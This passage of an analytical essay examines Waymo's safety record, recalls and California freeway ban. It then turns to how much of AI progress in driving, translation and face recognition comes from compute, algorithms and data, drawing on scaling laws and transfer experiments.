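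Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more serious crashes of all American driverless operators. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, against 66% of comparable crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving only human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Empty cars can't explain the fall in crashes that set off an airbag, because airbags work in them too.

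When the driverless cars crashed, they were also seldom the vehicle that hit the other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind about 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction.

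When a Waymo did contribute to a crash, it had usually stopped in a bad place. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and a driver who swerved round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. All of these descriptions come from Waymo, so they may favour the company. Jang found that a language model used to sort such reports tended to repeat the company's account of who hit whom, even when instructed to use only the points of contact.

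None of the studies compares Waymo with a good driver. The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or half asleep, and nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues note that doing better than the average driver does not necessarily make a car safe.

### Deaths and the 275-million-mile problem

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a fleet of thousands of cars can't prove much about them quickly. In 2016, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the cars are safer than people, this chance has to be no more than 5% for a car as dangerous as a human driver. That gives

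*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *F* was 0.0000000109 deaths per mile and *n* is about 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the first distance, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions by late August 2026 and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a row of cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, fell into the road, and died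 after another car ran him over and drove off. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's federal report on the crash. The third was in Dallas in August 2026, where police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

These deaths belong in the comparison even though other people caused them, because the human rate also includes people killed in crashes that someone else caused. The RAND method also works for a record that includes deaths. With two deaths, the total at the end of June, a fleet needs about 580 million miles to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than the national rate.

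A local comparison is more favorable to Waymo. On the streets of the institute's four cities, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That rate would produce about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths, but it is not conclusive. Waymo does not yet report a separate death rate because its cars have not driven enough miles.

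### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Companies in the United States must report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only American driverless service that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. For Amazon's Zoox, the institute found 10 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person might have reported. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is many or few for the distance driven. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had 50. It shut down its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle had thrown her into the car's path.

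Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash frequency. For operators other than Waymo, the driverless car was again much less often the one that hit the vehicle ahead, but this estimate is rough because only about 50 of their more serious crashes were available.

Tesla has published safety figures mainly for the Level 2 system in the cars it sells, and those figures reflect the drivers' performance as well as the software's. Its two-seat Cybercab has hardly any safety record of its own. NHTSA opened an investigation one day after the car's launch in Austin, the Los Angeles Times reports. An investigation opened that early mainly shows how closely the regulator is watching, and it does not establish that the car is unsafe.

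Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities, and American reporting rules don't cover that driving. Baidu said in late 2025 that its cars averaged one airbag deployment in about ten million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 per million miles counting only airbags in its own cars, and 0.29 counting airbags in any vehicle involved. The two companies can't be ranked without knowing which count Baidu used and how often human drivers crash on the same Chinese streets.

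### School buses, floodwater and closed lanes

These crash rates leave out most of the failures that led to Waymo's recalls, because those failures injured no one and often involved no collision. Under American law, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect together with a remedy. Waymo owns its cars, so its remedy is usually a software update that it sends to the whole fleet at once.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The school district in Austin then documented 19 such cases. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will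 recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo replied that nobody had been injured and that an update would fix a software problem it had found. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December.

Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's answer that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of tickets doesn't rule out unrecorded violations, but eight months without one suggests that the later changes helped.

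On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected the water and slowed the car, but did not stop it. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and changed its maps the same day, then recalled all 3,791 cars. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets.

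The freeway failures have had the largest consequences. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, when its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". In May 2026 police chased a Waymo that had driven through a construction zone with a couple on board. The company paused its freeway rides that month, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after its vehicles had driven into closed work zones more than a dozen times. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to the freeways in July.

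On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, according to Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after earlier corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

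Waymo answered that the US 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept testing there with trained staff at the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy. The other follows a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signals, but then something briefly hid the officer from view.

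A crash in Santa Monica is harder to judge. On 23 January 2026, near an elementary school at drop-off time, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that by its own model an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14 mph. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* raises the question of whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly, with children about and an SUV blocking the view, which a faster reaction doesn't settle. Federal investigators have been looking at whether the car was cautious enough for the location.

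### How a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

A crash rate averages over everything a car does, and nearly all of that is ordinary traffic. Suppose that people crash 4 times per million miles everywhere, and that a driverless car crashes 0.7 times per million miles in ordinary traffic. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 contains a scene which the software misreads, and that the car crashes there 50 times as often as a person would, or 200 times per million miles. Its overall rate is then

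0.9999 × 0.7 + 0.0001 × 200 = 0.72

The crash total barely changes, even though the car is dangerous in those scenes. For Waymo, there is even less reason to expect the two kinds of evidence to conflict, because its published crash rates exclude freeways, and a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not raise them.

Case reports can establish that a kind of failure exists and, sometimes, that a fix did not work, but not how common the failure is. Nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have encountered, so the 19 cases in Austin don't give a failure rate. Estimates based on one-day counts by bus drivers suggest that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times in a school year. Waymo's cars may well be better at this than the average driver, but the record is not enough to tell. Publicity distorts the picture further,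 because the press covers driverless cars that break the law.

In several of these cases, the sensors detected what they needed to. NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The car in April detected the water, and the one at the intersection tracked the officer until it lost sight of him or her. The cars failed to work out what the scene meant and would still mean moments later. A human driver knows that an officer who disappears behind a truck is still directing traffic, and that a child may be on the far side of a bus with its arm out. The causes may have been more mundane, such as a badly written rule or too few training examples. The public reports give little detail about what went wrong inside the software.

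The record shows some generalisation. Waymo's cars carry passengers in 15 metropolitan areas. Over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, one of the newer areas, they have had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Skills from Phoenix and San Francisco evidently carry over, with the help of new maps, to streets in another part of the country. In Chollet's terms, the system handles a good deal of variety within its domain.

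Waymo's system still needs far more experience than a person does. A teenager can pass a driving test after some dozens of hours at the wheel, though after sixteen years of learning how the world works, and needs to hear the rule about school buses only once. Waymo's system has been in development since 2009, when the project started at Google. One correction can reach the whole fleet overnight, but engineers first have to notice the mistake and prepare the correction. The first corrections for school buses and closed freeway lanes were not enough.

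## Processing power: how much of the progress it explains

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Similar networks had been reading handwritten digits since about 1990, but AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million parameters, and the team trained it on 1.2 million photographs. They could do this because they used graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games and which perform many simple calculations at once. Two of these chips finished the training in five to six days. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports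 that by 2012 such chips ran neural networks more than 35 times as fast as ordinary processors.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. But the success of their own network, AlexNet, also relied on the ImageNet collection, which was only three years old, and on recent methods to stop the network from memorising the photographs, such as switching off random parts of it during training. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name compute, data and algorithms as the three factors behind progress in AI. Algorithms here means the design of a network and the way engineers train it. All three improved before AlexNet and have kept improving since, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

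### How fast compute has grown

Before 2010, the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months, in line with improvements in chips. Since the early 2010s it has doubled about every six months, or grown fourfold a year, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). For the largest language models it has grown faster still, at fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026).

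Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26, about a billion times as many. That is the largest figure Epoch AI has for any training run, but developers rarely publish these numbers, so newer models may well have used more.

Measured in doublings, about three quarters of this growth in compute came from higher spending and one quarter from better chips. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year. Together, these would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed growth. If training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $500 million today would be followed three years later by one costing about $21 billion.

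The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold by early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips, both of which are much better in newer chips.

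If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and chip production grows 2.5-fold, the runs' share of new chips doubles every year. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers still use a minority of the world's AI compute, so this can continue for a while. After that, the runs could grow only as fast as chip production.

### Reaching the same score with less

Progress in algorithms can be measured by how much less compute engineers need to reach an old score. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, trained a series of later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations this took. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 as many as AlexNet. Chips following Moore's law, the old trend of steady improvement, would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. In translation, the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, matched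 a 2014 system with 1/61 of the compute.

The 44-fold figure depends somewhat on how much of AlexNet's training one counts. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs, and counting only those 62 would give a 30-fold figure.

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, or 18 doublings. Better algorithms let the networks of 2018 match AlexNet with 25 times less compute, which is between four and five doublings. Compute therefore supplied roughly 80% of the combined doublings. Hernandez and Brown think the 25-fold figure probably understates algorithmic progress, because a fixed score doesn't capture abilities that no earlier system had. They suggest that simply enlarging a 2013 Atari-playing program until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute.

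For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute had grown about ten million-fold. By the same count, compute's share is just over 60%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Its estimates of the efficiency gain are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

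A split like this assumes that compute and algorithms contribute separately. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give good reasons to doubt that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models and removed the improvements of the past decade, one at a time and then together. All the tested improvements together made the models only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word and keeps a running summary. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

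The gap closes mostly at larger scale. As an invented example, suppose that an old design's error falls as compute to the power of −0.08, a new design's falls as compute to the power of −0.10, and the two errors are equal at one unit of compute. To match the new design at *C* units, the old one needs *C*^1.25 units, so the new design saves a factor of *C*^0.25. The saving is tenfold at 10,000 units and a hundredfold at 100 million. Gundlach and colleagues measured a difference of this kind between LSTMs and Transformers. Extrapolating it to the compute of 2023, they get a total gain of 3,360-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text.

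The extrapolation is sensitive to the exponents and covers a long range, since their largest model had 29 million parameters. If it is about right, a good part of what looks like progress in algorithms is available only to those with a lot of compute. But someone still had to invent the Transformer, and more compute would not have made an LSTM scale as well.

Inventing such improvements does not always take much computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading language models and estimated the compute used to develop each. A team with only eight H100 chips could have developed half of them.

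### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a system's error falls as its compute, data or size grows. A common form is

error(*C*) = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *e*

where *C* is the training compute and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from the results of many training runs. The floor *e* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, for instance because the next word of a text is partly unpredictable. When *b* is small, each further gain becomes expensive. Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/*b*) times the compute. If *b* is 0.1, that is 2^10, or 1,024 times as much. With compute growing fourfold a year it takes five years, since 4^5 is also 1,024.

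Measured exponents give quite different answers. The table shows what a halving would take for several tasks, using the same fourfold growth.

| Task | Exponent *b* | Compute needed to halve the error | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, measured by Google DeepMind in 2022 | 0.154 | 90 times | 3.2 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.13 | 200 times | 3.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.11 | 500 times | 4.5 |
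| Language models, measured by Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700 times | 5.4 |
| English-to-French translation, scored with BLEU | 0.02 | 10^15 times | 25 |

The two language-model rows come from controlled experiments, in which researchers trained one kind of network at many sizes and counted only the error above the floor. Their compute estimates differ by nearly a factor of 20, partly because the teams used different texts and split them into pieces differently. The other rows are rougher estimates from regressions that Thompson and colleagues ran on published results. For ImageNet, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 130 to about 15,000 times the compute.

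A scaling law also predicts only the error that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, that is roughly how badly it predicts the next word. Researchers have to test separately whether a model that predicts words better can also translate a legal contract.

### Regressions across many systems

Thompson and colleagues at MIT reviewed 1,058 papers to see how closely accuracy follows compute, though many gave no usable figures. On ImageNet, differences in compute accounted for 43% of the differences in accuracy between systems. A time trend, which stands in for better algorithms, explained another 12%, and in this model three years of better algorithms improved accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The remaining 45% was unexplained, so networks from the same year with the same compute could differ a good deal in accuracy. For other tasks, including object detection and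 translation from English into French, the team had to estimate compute from the number of chips and the training time. This measure explained between 29% and 68% of the variation. For English to German it explained nothing useful, because the systems had all used similar amounts of compute.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) applied the same idea to chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the improvement. In chess, every tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, about half the distance between a master and a grandmaster. In all five fields, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. Similarly, the Epoch AI index of general models' ability rose by a steady six points a year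 before September 2024, while training compute multiplied. It has since risen by 14 points a year, after developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which also uses more compute each time a model runs.

Such percentages don't measure how much of the progress compute caused. Computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, yet the same paper cites a study that found a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. Software had evidently improved enormously, but hardware improved over the same years, and a regression can't easily separate the effects of two things that rise together. It can also attribute to compute the gains from improvements that only help on large machines, such as the Transformer.

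The translation result is also flawed because it depends on BLEU. Thompson and colleagues seem to treat 100 minus the BLEU score as the error rate, which was 54.4% for the best English-to-French system of the time. Because BLEU favours the reference translation's wording, even a perfect translator would have a high "error" rate. Thompson and colleagues' more optimistic projection was that reaching 30% would take 10^32 operations, about 200,000 times as many as Grok 4 needed. The systems that outscored the human translator in the 2025 contest used far less compute than that, so the poor exponent probably reflects the measure more than translation itself.

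### Faces

NIST's tests can't show how much compute developers spent on training, so the main public evidence comes from research systems. In 2015, Google researchers trained a smaller version of their FaceNet network on photo collections of different sizes, for 700 hours each time. At a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 non-matching pairs, the network missed 23.7% of matching pairs after training on 2.6 million photographs, 14.9% after 26 million and 13.8% after 260 million.

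Because the training time was fixed, this experiment mostly shows the effect of additional data. The first tenfold increase cut misses by more than a third, and the next by only 7%. A bigger network that trained for longer might have learned more from the largest collection. Developers later used both larger networks and photographs of more people, but NIST limits how long a program may take to process a photograph, which restricts the size of the networks that companies can enter.

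### Translation

The general models that now lead in translation have used more training compute than any narrow system. Two OpenAI models that were not trained specifically to translate provided early evidence that size mattered. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 11.5 BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) translating French news into English. GPT-3, a year later and more than 100 times as large, scored 39.2 after reading some example translations in its prompt.

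The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from compute, because GPT-3 was also trained on much more French text. GPT-2's makers had deliberately filtered out web pages in languages other than English, so it had seen very little French. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was not in English, which is a lot of text in a collection that large.

The billions spent on a general model overstate the cost of good translation, since the same training run also taught the model to program and to answer questions about chemistry. In Tencent's own tests, its much smaller translation model comes within a few points of the leaders. Much of the compute in the largest models may therefore matter little for ordinary sentences, though it probably helps more with harder ones that require some knowledge of the world.

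### Driving and the computer in the car

Waymo published the most direct evidence on compute for driving in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It trained 84 networks on 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by human safety drivers. Each network received the previous five seconds of data, including the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The networks had between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, and their training compute varied more than a hundredfold.

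The prediction error fell as compute grew, following a scaling law. To use more compute well, the network's size had to grow as compute to the power of 0.63 and the number of training examples as compute to the power of 0.44. With ten times the compute, the network had to be about four times as large and trained on nearly three times as many examples.

Baniodeh and colleagues also had the networks drive in simulation, since a network that predicts well doesn't necessarily drive well. After a short extra round of training to follow a route, each network drove through 30-second scenes, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or got much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures also fell as training compute rose. This matters because earlier studies, which compared networks of different designs, had often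 found that better prediction did not lead to better driving.

Both curves flatten at the upper end, though, and the formula fits them better with a floor added. The researchers could not tell whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits of the study, such as overlapping training examples and a simplified description of each scene. The failure count measures how closely a car imitates human drivers, so it is not a crash rate. The networks received a tidy list of objects rather than camera images, so the study cannot show whether more compute would help a car interpret a row of cones or an officer's signals.

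A driverless car has to do its calculations on board, within a fraction of a second and on limited power, whereas language models run in data centres and can take several seconds to answer. The Waymo researchers found that, for a given training budget, the best network for driving was about 50 times smaller than the best one for language, which makes it easier to fit into a car. They suspect that driving needs less stored knowledge than language, and that most driving data is repetitive, with long stretches of going straight. A car's computer can also compensate for a small network by sampling more possible futures from it, but beyond a certain point a larger network gives better results for the same amount of calculation.

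Data may limit progress more than processing power does. When the researchers left the Waymo car's own path out of the training data and used only the paths of other vehicles and pedestrians, the network still predicted the Waymo car's path fairly well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrated driving. Observations are easy to collect because every trip records dozens of other drivers, but rare cases remain rare in both kinds of data.

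### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers first build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps in the short run. Progress then stalls, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes theirs. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. The lesson is bitter because researchers like to see their own understanding of a problem used in the solution.

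A simulation by Thompson and colleagues shows how this can happen. They set up a prediction problem with 1,000 possible causes, of which only ten mattered. One model represented an expert who had picked nine of the ten correctly and got one wrong. Another considered all 1,000. With little data the expert's model was far better, but it stopped improving because it left out one of the causes that mattered. With enough data the second model overtook it, but needed far more computation.

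Translation followed Sutton's pattern closely, moving from hand-written grammar rules to statistics to neural networks. So did face recognition, where networks that learn their own features replaced features that engineers had designed. AlphaGo's tests are an example of what compute alone can do. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage pointed out that one version of the program ranged from amateur to professional strength depending only on its hardware, which ranged from one graphics chip to 280.

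Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher who had led MIT's AI laboratory, answered Sutton within days. He argued that human design had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. For example, people had designed the networks that won at ImageNet to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. In 2020 Google researchers tested something close to this by training a Transformer, which has much less of that knowledge built in, on images. It did worse than the older kind of network when both learned from about a million photographs, and better when both learned from hundreds of millions. This supports Sutton where data is abundant and Brooks where it is scarce. Both situations occur in driving, where there is plenty of data on ordinary traffic but little on closed freeway lanes.

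AlphaGo's success also involved more than hardware. Brundage noted that its team had 15 to 20 people, many of them among the best in the field, and that they used some hand-made features and trained it on a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the human games and hand-made features and became stronger, which supports Sutton's argument. But Go has fixed rules, so a program can generate unlimited practice by playing against itself. A driving simulator can also generate practice, but it is limited by what its makers know about how people and roads behave.

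Cost is another objection. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 5% error on ImageNet along the existing trend would cost about $100 billion, and they concluded that progress would soon become unaffordable without more efficient methods. Since then, developers have spent far more than most people expected and their methods have become more efficient, which has postponed the limit but not removed it. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027.

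I think Sutton's claim holds up best in a weaker form than people often quote. Methods that improve with more compute have prevailed in all three technologies, but researchers had to find them, and the best ones have differed a lot in how well they use compute.

### Compute and general intelligence

If progress in the three fields came from a general advance, gains in all of them should increase with computing power. Controlled evidence now shows that they do for driving and language, and weaker evidence suggests the same for face recognition. This makes it less likely that each field improved because of its own unrelated discoveries.

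The close link between computing power and performance is weak evidence about general intelligence, because computing power has also helped in many fields where nobody suspects general intelligence is involved. In a study of five fields by Thompson and colleagues, a tenfold increase in computing power made three-day weather forecasts more accurate by a third of a degree and raised the success rate of BP's oil wells by 43 percentage points. Such a link is likely whether or not machines are approaching general intelligence, so it should change opinions only a little.

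The abilities a system gains from more compute depend on its training task and data. More compute makes a face network better at matching faces and Waymo's networks better at predicting traffic, but neither acquires the other's skill. Brundage warned that progress on general methods for building narrow systems, such as those behind AlphaGo, does not necessarily bring much progress on building general systems. A language model gains more kinds of ability as it grows because many kinds of ability help it predict all sorts of text.

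Under Chollet's definition, much of this progress shows little gain in intelligence, because it came from giving systems more experience. The fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score is more relevant. Of the 44-fold reduction at AlexNet's level, a factor of 22 came from fewer passes through the same photographs, and only a factor of two from less computation per pass. So the networks did learn faster, though still from more than a million labelled photographs.

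## Can one system do many tasks? Experiments on breadth and transfer

In 2017 DeepMind tried AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, on Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Within a day of training it beat the strongest existing program in each game. DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the network trained on chess could not play Go.

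AlphaZero was a general method that produced three narrow systems. Similarly, engineers train face recognisers and driving systems by the same procedure of small corrections, and some of the networks have the same basic design, but the two kinds of system share no parameters. A common method makes the next narrow system easier to build but doesn't allow an existing one to take on a second task.

To test a system's breadth, researchers simply give it many tasks. Transfer, the use of what a system learned on one task to do better on another, takes a comparison. Researchers train one network on task B from scratch and another that has already learned task A, and count the examples each needs to reach the same score:

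saving = 1 − (examples needed after learning A) / (examples needed from scratch)

If the fresh network needs 10,000 examples and the experienced one needs 2,000, the saving is 80%. If the experienced one needs 12,000, the saving is −20%, so learning A did harm.

DeepMind tested both breadth and transfer in 2022 with Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. This training helped Gato learn some new control tasks from few examples, but it did not help with every new task. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training did best, perhaps because the game looks so different from Gato's training data.

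### General models and faces

Many general models accept photographs, so researchers can test them on faces without building anything new. One way is to use only the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and compare the numbers for two photographs as a face recogniser would. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) did this with encoders trained on captioned pictures, with no special training on faces. OpenCLIP did best on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the collection on which DeepFace almost matched people in 2014. It accepted about 97% of pairs showing the same person and 1% of pairs showing different people.

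OpenCLIP shows real breadth here, since nobody had trained it to match faces. But a false match rate of 1% is 10,000 times the rate NIST uses to compare systems on border photographs. The test pictures also show celebrities, whose names and faces are common in captioned web pictures.

General models match faces partly by using what surrounds the face. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) tested models on the same photographs, cropped more or less tightly. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, OpenCLIP, a general model, found 65% of matching pairs when only the face was visible and 82% when the hair, clothes and background were too. AdaFace, a dedicated face recogniser trained on tight crops, fell from 99% to 77% with the looser crop. Two news photographs of a politician may show the same podium, which helps a general model on this benchmark but would not help it at a passport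 gate.

The other way is to show a model two photographs and ask it in words how alike the faces are. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested openly available models on six public face collections and found that they lagged behind specialised models wherever the task required high precision. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs, and is 50% for guessing.

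The best model on the IJB-C collection was FaceLLM-8B, a language model trained further on faces, with an equal error rate of 5.1%. The next best had 8.5%, and four others had between 16% and 34%. Good dedicated recognisers miss only 3 to 4% of the matching pairs in IJB-C while accepting one in 10,000 of the non-matching pairs. The general models also benefited from having about 20 pictures per person, on average, over which the researchers combined the scores by averaging. On a second collection, with fewer than four pictures per person, several models that had been competitive had error rates of about 35%.

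Language models write their similarity scores as text, and these scores are coarse. One model produced only two different scores, and only four models gave scores fine enough to set a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 non-matching pairs. Searching a national database requires a threshold thousands of times stricter.

These were small, open models, and the strongest commercial ones are harder to test. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, its first widely available model that could read images, to refuse to identify people from photographs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude will not name people from their faces either. If a benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, its scores partly measure company policy.

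General models can attempt far more face tasks than any recogniser. In *FaceXBench*, Narayan, VS and Patel (2025) tested 28 models with 5,000 multiple-choice questions on 14 face tasks, including recognising faces, analysing their attributes and finding their parts. Even the leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a lot of room for improvement.

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (August 2026) compares general models with three dedicated recognisers on the same pairs of photographs. The aim is still modest: the general models should come close to the dedicated ones, not beat them, while also explaining their decisions in words. An explanation could be useful to a detective, provided that it describes what produced the score.

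### General models in cars

Waymo built a research system called *EMMA* (2024) to test the idea of a general model that drives. The company started with Google's Gemini and trained it further on driving. The model receives camera images and a prompt, and it answers in text. Depending on the prompt, it gives a path as a list of coordinates for the next few seconds, the positions and sizes of other road users, or the lanes. Conventional systems use separate components for these tasks.

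EMMA equalled or beat the best published systems on several benchmarks. A single model trained on several tasks together matched, and sometimes beat, models trained on one task each. This is transfer in the strict sense, though all the tasks were parts of driving. Having the model write out its reasoning before choosing a path improved its planning by 6.7%.

EMMA could take in only a few camera frames at a time, could not use lasers or radar, and needed too much computation for a car. Later designs work around these limits. In the design Waymo described in December 2025, one large network combines the sensors and reacts quickly, while a version of Gemini trained further on Waymo's driving data handles scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Waymo then trains smaller networks to imitate the large ones and runs those in the car. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, also from late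 2025, writes a short reason for each manoeuvre before planning it. Its plans for difficult cases were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that did not reason, and it answered within a tenth of a second in a test car.

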